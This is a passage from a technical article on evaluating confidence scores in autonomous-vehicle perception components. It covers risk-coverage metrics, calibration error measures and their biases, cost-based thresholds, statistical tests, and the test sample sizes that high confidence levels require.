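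They propose dividing the errors that pass the gate by all outputs, rather than only by those that pass. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors, and it has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

Here, a is the accuracy and AUROC is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.50 for Model A and 0.72 for Model B, which gives AUGRC values of 0.050 and 0.030. A perfect ranking would give 0.005. By this formula, a developer can reduce undetected errors by improving either the ranking or the model's accuracy.

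High-scoring errors are what a safety engineer fears, but the extra weight AURC gives them comes from thresholds so strict that almost nothing passes. No vehicle would operate at such thresholds. Both areas are for comparing methods, while a safety case needs the point on the curve where the system will run.

### Writing the gate's performance as a requirement

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for autonomous systems at the consultancy Adelard, suggest stating that point as two rates taken from earlier research. Both are shares of all inputs, for a given threshold:

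- The remaining error rate (RER) is the share that the component gets wrong with a score at or above the threshold.
- The remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share that it gets right with a score at or above the threshold.

A gate that passes only Model B's 0.99 outputs has an RER of 4% and an RAR of 76%, and sends the remaining 20% to the fallback. The selective risk is 4/80, or 5%. RER roughly measures safety, and RAR roughly measures usefulness. A component that sends every output to the fallback has an RER of zero, so a requirement has to set both a maximum RER and a minimum RAR.

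Bloomfield and colleagues report that some methods achieved an RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1% on a benchmark of German traffic signs. They take this as a sign that such requirements are feasible, but say real systems would need significantly better results. At ten frames a second, an RER of 0.1% would mean one undetected error every 100 seconds on average.

The same experiments illustrate why a good ranking is enough here. One method trained the network to output its own confidence, and another, a deep ensemble, averaged several independently trained networks. The learned confidence was usually lower than the ensemble's, yet both methods gave similar trade-offs between RER and RAR. Suitable thresholds were near 0.7 for the learned confidence and 0.9 for the ensemble. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a requirement cannot name a confidence threshold and should instead specify RER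 and RAR, with the developer determining a new threshold every time the model is trained.

In the stop-sign example, a limit on the rate of false signs and a rule for choosing the threshold would have removed the ambiguity in SR2 without requiring calibrated scores.

### What the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues found

If a gate needs only a good ranking, its designers need to know which scores rank well. Before the work of Jaeger and colleagues, separate research communities worked on detecting misclassifications, recognising unfamiliar inputs, estimating uncertainty and selective classification. They all said their goal was the safe use of classifiers, but each compared its methods mainly with its own baselines.

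Jaeger and colleagues tested about a dozen confidence scores from all four fields on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. Besides ordinary test images, they used images with artificial corruptions such as blur, images of unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and images of new classes. They ran most experiments five times and compared the methods by AURC, so that a method could score better through higher accuracy as well as better ranking.

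No method from the literature beat the plain softmax score across this range. On the ordinary test set of wildlife photographs, the softmax score of a convolutional network had an AURC of 0.062 (lower is better). ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate whether the classifier is right, had 0.143. Averaging the softmax scores over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off gave 0.053. But ConfidNet beat the plain softmax score on the tissue slides, at 0.005 against 0.010, so a specialised method can be worth trying on a particular task.

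Methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs did best only when the images came from an entirely different task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. On corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, the softmax scores were usually better. A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so engineers have reason to be cautious about relying on monitors that flag images unlike the training data, such as the one in the taxiing aircraft, to catch the network's ordinary mistakes.

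The vision transformer had a better AURC than the convolutional network on five of the six datasets because it was more accurate. The two models' rankings were about equally good.

The benchmark tested image classifiers, most of them small by current standards, and none of the tasks was driving. Its results support using the softmax score as the baseline that any proposed confidence method has to beat on the developer's own data, but they do not establish that the score is good enough for a monitor.

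Traub and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original benchmark, later reran it with AUGRC. The three best methods changed on five of the six datasets, so the ranking of methods depends partly on the metric. Rabanser and Papernot tested deep ensembles, which the original benchmark had left out, on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks reduced the distance from the ideal curve more than any other method they tried. Temperature scaling improved the expected calibration error (ECE) but left that distance largely unchanged.

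### Whether calibrating a component helps or harms its ranking

Researchers disagree about how calibration affects error detection, partly because they use "calibration" for different procedures. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) reports that many calibration methods make errors harder to detect. Its main examples are changes to training, such as mixup (training on blends of two images) and focal loss (a loss function that gives less weight to easy examples). These lower the scores of all outputs, including correct ones, so the average score matches the accuracy better, but the scores of correct and wrong outputs overlap more. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) finds the same harm on ImageNet, a set of over a million images in 1,000 classes, and finds that popular methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs also cause it.

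*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) replies that calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks if done properly. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* itself allows for this and presents a method that improves both calibration and error detection.

The disagreement shrinks once retraining is separated from correcting the scores afterwards. A strictly increasing correction of a single score leaves the ranking unchanged. Retraining changes the network, so it can improve or worsen the ranking. A supplier who reports a lower ECE after retraining should also report the risk-coverage curve from before and after, because the ECE alone would not show whether the gate now lets more errors through.

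### The threshold that costs imply

So far the threshold has come from data. A system can also calculate it from the costs of its choices, and this is where calibration becomes necessary. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, F the cost of acting on a wrong output and c the cost of the fallback. Suppose that acting on a correct output costs nothing and that the fallback costs the same whether or not the output was right. Acting then costs (1 − p) · F on average, so the system should act only if

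(1 − p) · F < c, which means p > 1 − c/F.

If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as using the fallback, the threshold is 0.999. This comparison has to include the fallback's own dangers, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking. Otherwise, the threshold will be too high and the vehicle will brake too often.

The formula compares a probability with a cost ratio, so it works only if the score is that probability.

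Applying the rule to the earlier models shows what calibration and resolution are each worth. The table gives the total cost over 1,000 outputs when the fallback costs 1:

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Model A | Model B as it stands | Model B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

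When a failure costs 15, Model B's ability to separate outputs saves 200 units, and its overconfidence does no harm because 0.99 and 0.95 are both above the threshold. When a failure costs 50, the overconfidence causes the system to accept the 0.99 outputs and make 40 errors. Those errors and the 200 fallbacks together cost more than twice as much as always falling back. Model A is then the better choice, despite its worse Brier score. The recalibrated Model B is never worse than either of the others.

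When a failure is assigned a loss of 1,000, none of the three ever acts. Recalibration can't change this, because even the better of B's two groups is wrong 5% of the time, and the rule allows at most 0.1%. The vehicle could act only with a better network, or one that can pick out a much safer group of outputs.

### Why a tuned gate is sometimes not enough

A good ranking is enough when the harm from a failure and the harm from braking are fixed, because a developer who knows both can tune the gate on test data to minimise the total. In a moving vehicle, however, they change. Braking does little harm on an empty road and a lot with a lorry close behind. If a failure does 1,000 units of harm and braking does 1 on the empty road and 20 in front of the lorry, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.98. At walking speed, a failure may do far less than 1,000 units of harm, and the threshold falls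 again.

A developer who tunes a threshold for every cost ratio has in effect calibrated the scores. The right threshold for a ratio c/F is the score at which a share 1 − c/F of the outputs is correct. A table of these thresholds for all ratios therefore gives the share of outputs that are correct at each score, which is the same function that post-hoc recalibration fits.

Tuning a gate to an average error rate can also give a different threshold from the cost rule. Suppose 1,000 outputs pass a gate, with 10 errors among the 100 lowest-scoring outputs and none among the other 900. The average error rate is 1%, which may well satisfy the requirement. But if a failure is 50 times as bad as using the fallback, the system should act only on outputs with an error rate below 2%. The 100 lowest-scoring outputs have an error rate of 10%, so they should have gone to the fallback. An engineer therefore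 has to check the error rate just above the threshold as well as the average.

Uncalibrated scores also cause trouble when a component is replaced. If an engineer swapped the learned confidence described by Bloomfield and colleagues for the deep ensemble and kept the threshold of 0.7, the gate would pass errors that a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped. With calibrated scores, 0.99 means the same error rate for both versions, so software that uses the score doesn't need to change. Calibration is therefore useful as an agreement between suppliers about what a score means, particularly when several programs use the score and nobody can retune them all after each update. The supplier still has to check the calibration of every new version.

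Finally, software that combines scores from different sources needs them on a common scale. Lane lists this use among the main reasons to study calibration. Even if each sensor ranks its cases perfectly, the sum of their log-odds can be wrong when the scores are miscalibrated.

### When conditions change, and when the component is weak

A threshold tuned on one kind of data may be unreliable on another. Jaeger and colleagues set a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, using an algorithm that accepts as many outputs as possible while keeping the error rate below 15% with a chosen level of statistical confidence. On ordinary test images, the limit held almost exactly without any calibration. On corrupted images, the error rate began to exceed the limit.

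Calibrated scores have an advantage over a ranking when the mix of inputs changes but the error rate at each score stays the same. Suppose a gate passes outputs with calibrated scores of either 0.99 or 0.95. In the test data, three quarters of the passed outputs have the higher score, so the error rate is 2%. In operation, harder scenes become more common and only a quarter have the higher score. The error rate doubles to 4%, and the tuned gate no longer meets its target. Because the scores are still calibrated, the average score of the passed outputs falls from 0.98 to 0.96. A monitor can detect this drop without knowing which outputs are wrong.

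That advantage disappears if the change also affects how often outputs with a given score are correct. For example, if fog makes outputs scored 0.99 wrong one time in ten, the tuned gate and the cost rule both fail, and the average score does not reveal the problem. Only test data from the changed conditions can establish whether a real change has this effect.

Calibration also cannot make up for a weak component. Levine (2022), in *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems*, compares car detectors that use one camera image with detectors that also get depth information from a second camera. When he blurred the images, the average precision of one single-image detector fell to 0.019, making it practically useless, while the same design with height information from the second camera still scored 0.551. Yet the useless detector had the slightly better Brier score (0.949 against 0.970, where lower is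 better), so anyone choosing between the two by Brier score alone would have picked it. Levine uses the Brier score to measure calibration, although it also reflects resolution and accuracy.

Calibration and ranking tests also assess only the outputs a model produces. A detector that draws no box around a pedestrian gives no score to test, so even a perfect result on either test doesn't rule out missed objects.

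This suggests putting accuracy and resolution ahead of calibration when choosing between candidate networks. A developer can usually correct a badly scaled score with held-out data, but a score that fails to separate good outputs from bad needs a different model or more information. Once the network is fixed, calibration takes priority, because it may be the only one of the three that the developer can still improve.

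### A decision procedure for each consumer

An engineer can work through these steps for every piece of software that reads the score:

1. Set a minimum for accuracy, including a limit on missed objects, whatever the consumer. If the consumer receives only a yes or no after a gate, as the emergency braking controller described earlier does, measure the detection rates in each driving state and apply the remaining steps to the gate itself.
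2. For a gate with one threshold and fixed costs, require good ranking. Specify a maximum RER and a minimum RAR in each important slice, and have the developer reset the threshold after each retraining.
3. For a gate or object database that compares scores across classes, require either a separate threshold for each class or scores calibrated class by class.
4. For a runtime monitor, look at the ranking first. If the risk-coverage curve is nearly flat, reject the score as a monitoring signal, however well calibrated it is. If the curve is good and the threshold comes from a cost ratio, require calibration around that threshold as well.
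5. For any consumer whose threshold moves with the situation, require calibration over the whole range in which the threshold can lie.
6. For fusion and tracking, require calibrated probabilities, with the closest checks near 0 and 1, and test separately whether the errors are independent between sensors and frames.
7. For a planner that weighs expected harm, require calibration for every class with severe consequences, including those that rarely get the highest score.
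8. For a predictor of whether an end-to-end system will stay safe, treat the prediction as the score and go back to step 4 if it triggers a fallback at a fixed threshold, or to step 5 if the threshold varies.

If several consumers use the same score, it has to meet the strictest of their requirements. A supplier who doesn't know who will use the score should assume that someone will calculate with it.

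## Measuring calibration error

Fusion software, planners and monitors with cost-based thresholds need calibrated scores, so an engineer has to measure how far a component's scores are from that. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs:

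ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |a_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N the total, a_b the share correct and s_b the mean score. For the invented test set of 1,000 outputs used earlier to explain reliability diagrams, the calculation looks like this:

| Score range | Outputs | Gap | Weight × gap | Errors implied by the scores | Errors made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 36 | 36 |
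| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 30 | 42 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 30 | 54 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 15 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | | **0.096** | 146 | 242 |

The ECE is 0.096, so the scores are off by 9.6 percentage points on average.

### High-score errors that the average hides

The last two columns matter more to a safety engineer, although they are not part of the ECE. In the top bin, the component made 70 errors where its scores imply 15, nearly five times as many. In the bin below, it made 54 where the scores imply 30, even though that bin has the larger gap.

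A gap measured in percentage points can understate miscalibration when scores are near 1. A component that is right 99% of the time at a score of 0.999 has a gap of only 0.009, but it makes ten times as many errors as would be expected from its score. Lane makes the same criticism of ECE for scores near zero. ECE also weights each bin by its share of the outputs, so large gaps have little effect on it when the dangerous outputs are rare. If 100 outputs out of 10,000 have a score of 0.99 and half of them are wrong, they add less than 0.005 to the ECE.

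A simple remedy is to divide the number of errors above each threshold the system uses by the number expected from the scores. Lane lists a similar ratio for a whole test set.

### Variants of ECE

Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, many of them attempts to repair ECE. These are the main variants for a classifier:

| Measure | Difference from ECE | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
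| Maximum calibration error | Uses the largest gap in any bin (0.12 above) | One bad score range can't disappear in an average | A nearly empty bin or a shifted bin edge can decide the result |
| Adaptive calibration error | Puts the same number of outputs in every bin | No bin is nearly empty | Bins become wide where scores are rare, which hides variation there |
| Classwise calibration error | Compares every class's score with that class's frequency, then averages over classes | ECE normally covers only the class with the highest score | Many tiny scores for unlikely classes can swamp the average |
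| Kernel or smooth calibration error | Replaces bins with a weighted average over outputs with similar scores | The result doesn't jump at bin edges | Someone must choose the amount of smoothing, or a rule for it, and the result is harder to check by hand |

Lane suggests that maximum calibration error may suit safety-critical uses best because it measures the worst case. But on a small test set, the bin with the largest error is often just the noisiest one.

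Smoothing can remove large jumps in the ECE. Suppose every output has a score of 0.9 and 90% are correct, so the ECE is zero. If the scores of the correct outputs rise to 0.901 and those of the wrong ones fall to 0.899, a bin edge at 0.9 separates the two groups, and the ECE jumps to 0.18. A smooth estimate stays close to zero because it averages over both sides of the edge.

Evidence on the accuracy of kernel estimators is mixed. Lane describes two comparisons. In one, on synthetic data, a kernel estimator was always more accurate than binned ECE. In the other, the same estimator was more biased than every binned measure tested, perhaps because of its default settings.

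### Why a small test set inflates ECE

If a perfectly calibrated component gives 100 outputs a score of 0.9, the number of correct outputs will rarely be exactly 90. The standard deviation of the share correct is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the average distance from 0.9 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.024. ECE uses absolute values, so a bin that is too high by chance doesn't cancel one that is too low. Ten bins like this therefore give an ECE of about 0.024, even though the true error is zero. Four times as much data halves this figure.

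In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by simulation. They fitted curves to the scores of real image classifiers and generated artificial test sets for which they could calculate the true error. The most common version of ECE, which uses 15 bins of equal width, was biased, especially for perfectly calibrated models, where the bias was worst.

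ECE is inflated when bins contain few outputs, which makes comparisons between test sets of different sizes unfair. A night-time slice with 100 outputs per bin would have ten times the ECE of a daytime slice with 10,000 per bin, even if the component were perfectly calibrated in both. The inflation also affects engineering decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose between three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Their choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers.

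A correction has existed in meteorology since 2012. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed it for components that output a fixed set of values. It works on squared gaps, and subtracts from each one the part that chance would produce:

corrected squared gap = (s_b − a_b)² − a_b(1 − a_b) / (n_b − 1)

If 84 of 100 outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0014. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0022, which is a gap of 0.047 instead of 0.06. If 87 are correct, the result is slightly negative, so there is no sign of miscalibration in the data. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for a given relative precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and with the number of bins itself for the uncorrected one.

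Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of outputs reduce the bias too. They also propose adding bins as long as the share correct rises from each bin to the next. This version gave the right choice of recalibration method in seven of the ten cases. It was less biased than the meteorologists' correction when models were miscalibrated, but more biased when they were perfectly calibrated. This rule for adding bins assumes that a higher score never means lower accuracy, which an engineer should check. If a detector were most confident about reflections, for example, the rule would stop at a few wide bins and could hide the fault.

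Lane reports that even with these two estimators, an analyst needs at least 500 samples to reliably detect a calibration error of 10% and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

### Why bins can also understate the error

Bins that are too wide can hide calibration error. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 contains equal numbers of outputs with scores of 0.92 and 0.98. Those scored 0.92 are correct 97% of the time, and those scored 0.98 are correct 93% of the time. The bin's mean score and share correct are both 0.95, so the gap between them is zero. If the two groups were in separate bins, each bin would have a gap of 0.05.

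Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can never overstate the true calibration error. They also show that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This affects post-hoc recalibration methods such as temperature scaling, which can output any value between 0 and 1. In an ImageNet experiment, they recalibrated a network with a similar scaling method on 20,000 images, chose bins on 5,000 and measured the error on 25,000. With the usual 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

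Finer bins are also noisier, which raises the measured error. An engineer who sees the same increase on a small test set can't tell the two causes apart without correcting for chance.

No finite test set can determine the true calibration error without an assumption about how smoothly accuracy changes with the confidence score. The extreme case requires accuracy to vary widely within every bin, which seems unlikely for a real network. A modest smoothness assumption is therefore reasonable for most engineering purposes, provided that the test report gives the measured error for several bin counts.

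Where an assessor won't accept that assumption, the component can output a fixed set of scores. Kumar and colleagues propose a method for this:

1. Fit a smooth correction function to part of the held-out data.
2. Use a second part to choose bins with equal numbers of outputs.
3. Replace every score in a bin with the average of the function's values there, computed on a third part.

An analyst can then check each possible score directly. With 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, this method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning, which outputs the share of correct predictions in each bin. Both methods create tied scores, so a gate that relies on a fine ranking should keep using the original score.

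Lane concludes that no metric is best in all conditions, but suggests two from one large comparison for general use. One is expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins that each hold the same number of predictions. The other is a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a few straight lines fitted to the share of correct predictions. Lane is wary of using metrics that rely on random sampling in safety assurance, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

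### Errors that cancel between slices

None of these corrections helps when outputs with the same score differ in accuracy. The earlier detector that gave every output a score of 0.9 has an overall ECE of zero, but its ECE is 0.05 by day, when it is underconfident, and 0.20 at night, when it is overconfident.

Lane describes research that found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Scores tended to be too high for inputs unlike most of the data and too low for typical ones, so the two errors partly cancelled. The researchers therefore sorted outputs into ten groups by similarity to other data and into 15 bins by score. The calibration error measured this way is never lower than the ordinary ECE for the same component and data.

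A component is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within every slice in a large collection, including overlapping slices such as "night", "pedestrians" and "pedestrians at night". This comes closer to what a safety argument needs, but the available data limit how many slices anyone can check. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and occlusion, define 32 combinations. With ten score bins per combination and 100 outputs per bin, a test needs 32,000 outputs if they are evenly spread. Ten conditions would require about a million. Real data are not evenly spread, so both tests would need more outputs in practice.

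A second limit is that testing more slices produces more false alarms. If an engineer tests 32 separate slices of a perfectly calibrated component, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. A standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of slices, but the test in each slice then gets weaker as slices are added. For 100 outputs with a score of 0.9, dividing by 32 raises the smallest gap that counts as evidence of miscalibration from about 6 percentage points to over 9.

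The engineer should choose the slices from the hazard analysis before looking at the results, and collect extra data for the rare, dangerous ones. Lane describes a diagram for finding slices that nobody thought of, which splits each bin into the two groups of inputs with the largest difference in accuracy. This search will also find differences due to chance, so any slice it finds needs confirming on new data.

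### Top-label, classwise and full calibration

Errors can also cancel between classes. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct 90% of the time when the label is "car" and 70% of the time when it is "pedestrian". If the two labels are equally common, the component has perfect top-label calibration, which considers only the highest score. Classwise calibration error detects this problem. Kumar and colleagues use a version in which each class has its own weight, so a developer can give pedestrians more weight than traffic cones.

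Full multiclass calibration requires the whole set of scores to be right together. The following invented component is calibrated classwise but not fully. Its four sets of scores are equally common:

| Score: pedestrian / cyclist / background | Actual frequency: pedestrian / cyclist / background |
|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.8 |
| 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.6 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
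| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |

Across the two rows with a pedestrian score of 0.1, a pedestrian is present 10% of the time, and the other scores also match their frequencies. But when the component outputs the scores in the first row, the chance of a pedestrian is twice the pedestrian score. A planner that weighs harm to pedestrians and cyclists differently would therefore miscalculate the total expected harm.

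*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains that full calibration is hard to measure because the analyst has to estimate frequencies for each set of scores instead of for a single number. With ten classes and scores rounded to the nearest 0.1, there are 92,378 possible sets, and most would never occur in a test. Lane considers binning impractical here and describes kernel methods that compare pairs of outputs. One of these methods worked well in tests with up to 1,000 classes but is slow on large datasets.

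For most perception components, a classwise test of the dangerous classes is probably the best compromise. If the planner uses only a few groups of classes, such as "person", "vehicle" and "nothing", the developer can add up the scores within each group and test full calibration on the totals.

### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

ECE treats both directions alike, although overconfidence can leave a fallback off when the system needs it, while underconfidence usually triggers it needlessly. Leaving out the absolute value gives a signed measure:

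signed calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · (a_b − s_b)

The sum equals the accuracy minus the average score, however the scores are binned, so a negative value means overconfidence. For the test set above, it is −0.096. Chance deviations cancel on average, so a small test set doesn't inflate it.

Real errors can also cancel in the signed error. If half the outputs have a score of 0.60 and are correct 70% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.95 and are correct 85% of the time, the signed error is zero but the ECE is 0.10. As Lane notes, a signed error smaller in size than the ECE indicates that the component is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. Adding up the overconfident and underconfident gaps separately is clearer. Here each contributes 0.05 to the ECE, and the high-scoring outputs are the overconfident ones.

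For a single class, whether overconfidence or underconfidence is dangerous depends on the event. In the earlier fusion example, the camera's score of 1% for the obstacle was underconfident and kept the car from braking.

### Proper scoring rules as a companion

Model A, described earlier, gives every output a score of 0.90 and has an ECE of zero. Its weakness shows up under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which also depends on resolution. The Brier score needs no bins, and the size of the test set doesn't bias it.

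Lane relays a recommendation to report the square root of the Brier score when samples are few, because the true calibration error can't be higher than this value. This upper bound is often too loose to be useful. For Model A, the square root is 0.30, but the calibration error is zero.

Cross-entropy, the other common choice, penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong output with a score of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the sum, while a correct one adds 0.001. A score of exactly 1 on a wrong output makes the total infinite. A safety engineer may want that severity, but a few mislabelled images can dominate the result, so the Brier score is safer when the labels contain errors.

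A proper scoring rule can also measure calibration error separately from the rest of the score. *V-ECE* (2026) describes work from 2025 that defines the error as how much the best possible recalibration would improve the score. For the Brier score, this improvement equals the reliability term, which was 0.0033 for the earlier Model B. In practice an analyst has to fit the recalibration on separate data, and a poor fit makes the error look smaller than it is.

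### Tests and confidence intervals

In the top bin of the example, 86% of 500 outputs are correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 89%. The mean score in that bin is 0.97, so the component is overconfident by 8 to 14 percentage points. Intervals like this are often the most useful result because they show the size and direction of the error at the scores on which the system acts.

To test the ECE as a whole, an analyst can simulate a perfectly calibrated component by keeping the scores and randomly marking each output as correct with a probability equal to its score. Repeating this a thousand times shows which ECE values occur by chance. In the example, these values would average about 0.018, far below the observed 0.096. Lane calls the general technique consistency resampling, and cites a comparison in which tests combining it with ECE were unreliable and became less reliable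 as the number of classes increased.

Other tests use a formula instead of simulation:

- The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, popular in medicine, adds up n_b(a_b − s_b)² / (s_b(1 − s_b)) over the bins. The example gives about 238, while a calibrated component would exceed 12 less than once in 20 tests. The division gives extra weight to gaps near 0 and 1, and the top bin contributes 208 of the total.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure needs no bins. The analyst sorts the outputs by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus score, and divides the largest deviation from zero by the number of outputs. Lane sees the lack of arbitrary settings as an advantage when a regulator has to check compliance.

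A test that finds no miscalibration doesn't show that a component is calibrated. If a component is right only 85% of the time when its score is 0.9, a standard test on 100 such outputs will miss the overconfidence more than half the time. But on a very large test set, even trivial errors become statistically significant. A safety requirement should instead be that the whole confidence interval for overconfidence lies below a set tolerance.

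For measures without a simple formula, analysts use bootstrapping, which recomputes the measure on many random resamples of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling shows the variance of an estimate but not its bias, so a bootstrap interval around an uncorrected ECE can be centred on the wrong value. For video data, analysts should resample whole drives, because treating neighbouring frames as independent makes the interval too narrow.

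### What a test report should state

All these measures rely on labels to determine whether an output was correct. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested what happens when people disagree about the label. He fitted temperature scaling once to single labels and once to the full distribution of human answers, then compared the two fits' Brier scores against that distribution. For small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people, the difference was at most 0.003. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 0.079. The models were small. The image result suggests that the choice of labels matters little for clear pictures, but it may matter more for ambiguous ones, such as a distant shape at dusk.

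Hoss and colleagues divide a perception test into a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference. A calibration report can follow the same order, after identifying the exact software version and confirming that nobody used the test data for training or recalibration:

- **Criterion:** the software that uses the score, the kind of calibration it needs (top-label, classwise or full), the dangerous direction of error, and the tolerance, all fixed before the test.
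- **Metric:** the formula, since "MCE" can mean maximum or marginal calibration error and "ACE" adaptive or average; the type of bins and results for several numbers of them; any correction for chance; overconfidence and underconfidence separately; the errors made and implied above each threshold in use; a proper score; and confidence intervals, with the unit of resampling.
- **Scenario:** the operating conditions covered, the slices and the reason for choosing each, the number of slices tested, and the counts of outputs and errors in every bin of every slice.
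- **Reference:** how many people labelled each example, how they settled disagreements, and the estimated rate of labelling errors. If that rate is 1%, the test can't confirm a score of 0.999.

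## How many test samples high confidence levels require

If a component gives some of its outputs a score of 0.999, at most one in a thousand of those outputs should be wrong. This has to be verified on test data before the score is used in a planner or a cost-based threshold. The lower the claimed error rate, the more data this takes.

### The zero-error bound

Let p be the true error rate among the outputs with this score, and suppose that errors on different test samples are independent. One output is correct with probability 1 − p, so n outputs are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, an engineer makes n so large that a component at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without an error:

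(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A score of 0.999 (p = 0.001) requires 2,995 error-free samples, and a score of 0.9999 requires 29,956. The required number n is roughly 3/p, so each additional nine in the score makes the test set about ten times larger.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a limit on the error rate means that, if the rate were above the limit, the test would have produced so few errors at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

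The zero-error test often fails good components. A component that errs exactly once in a thousand outputs, and is therefore perfectly calibrated, passes only 5% of the time. One that errs once in 10,000 still fails about a quarter of the time.

### Allowing for some errors

The exact binomial bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, extends the calculation to tests with errors. After k errors in n samples, the upper limit on the error rate is the p that solves

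P(k or fewer errors in n samples | p) = 0.05

The table gives the number of samples at which this limit falls to the rate that the score implies:

| Errors found | Samples for 0.99 | Samples for 0.999 | Samples for 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,959 | 169,619 |

The engineer has to choose a row before the test. Someone who starts with 2,995 samples, finds an error and keeps adding samples until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad component.

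These bounds say how much data it takes to accept a component. How much it takes to catch an overconfident one is a question of power, the chance that a test detects a fault of a given size. Suppose outputs scored 0.999 are really correct 99.8% of the time, so that the component makes twice as many errors as it should. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the usual approximation is

n ≈ [1.645 · √(0.001 · 0.999) + 0.842 · √(0.002 · 0.998)]² / 0.001² ≈ 8,000

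An exact test needs closer to 9,000 samples, because errors come in whole numbers. With 2,000 samples, the test would miss the doubled error rate nearly four times in five. Using ECE instead would still require a large test set, because chance alone can easily move ECE by 0.001 on a small one.

### What multiplies these numbers

Only outputs in the relevant score band and slice count towards n. If half of a detector's outputs score around 0.999 and 2% of those are pedestrians at night, the developer needs to label about 300,000 outputs to get 2,995 usable samples, unless they specifically film pedestrians at night.

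Even a large log may contain few of the decisions needed to estimate a particular error rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that allows or stops planned manoeuvres. Its log for one slice holds 50,000 decisions with four errors, two false alarms and two missed hazards. The exact upper bound on the overall error rate is about 1 in 5,500, which looks good. But if only 500 of those decisions involved a real hazard, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 80.

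If the developer will release the component for whichever slices pass, each extra slice adds another chance of accepting a bad one, so the 5% must again be divided by the number of slices. For 32 slices, this raises the requirement for 0.999 from 2,995 to 6,459 samples per slice, or about 207,000 in total. If release requires every slice to pass, the correction is unnecessary, because a bad slice still has only a 5% chance of passing and the component is not released if it fails.

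Video makes the sample look larger than it is. If m frames show the same object, and the errors in any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured error rate grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 30 frames per object and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 15.5. Thirty frames of one pedestrian therefore count as about two independent samples, and a test that requires 2,995 independent samples needs about 46,400 frames of about 1,550 different objects. A more cautious tester would count each object as one sample.

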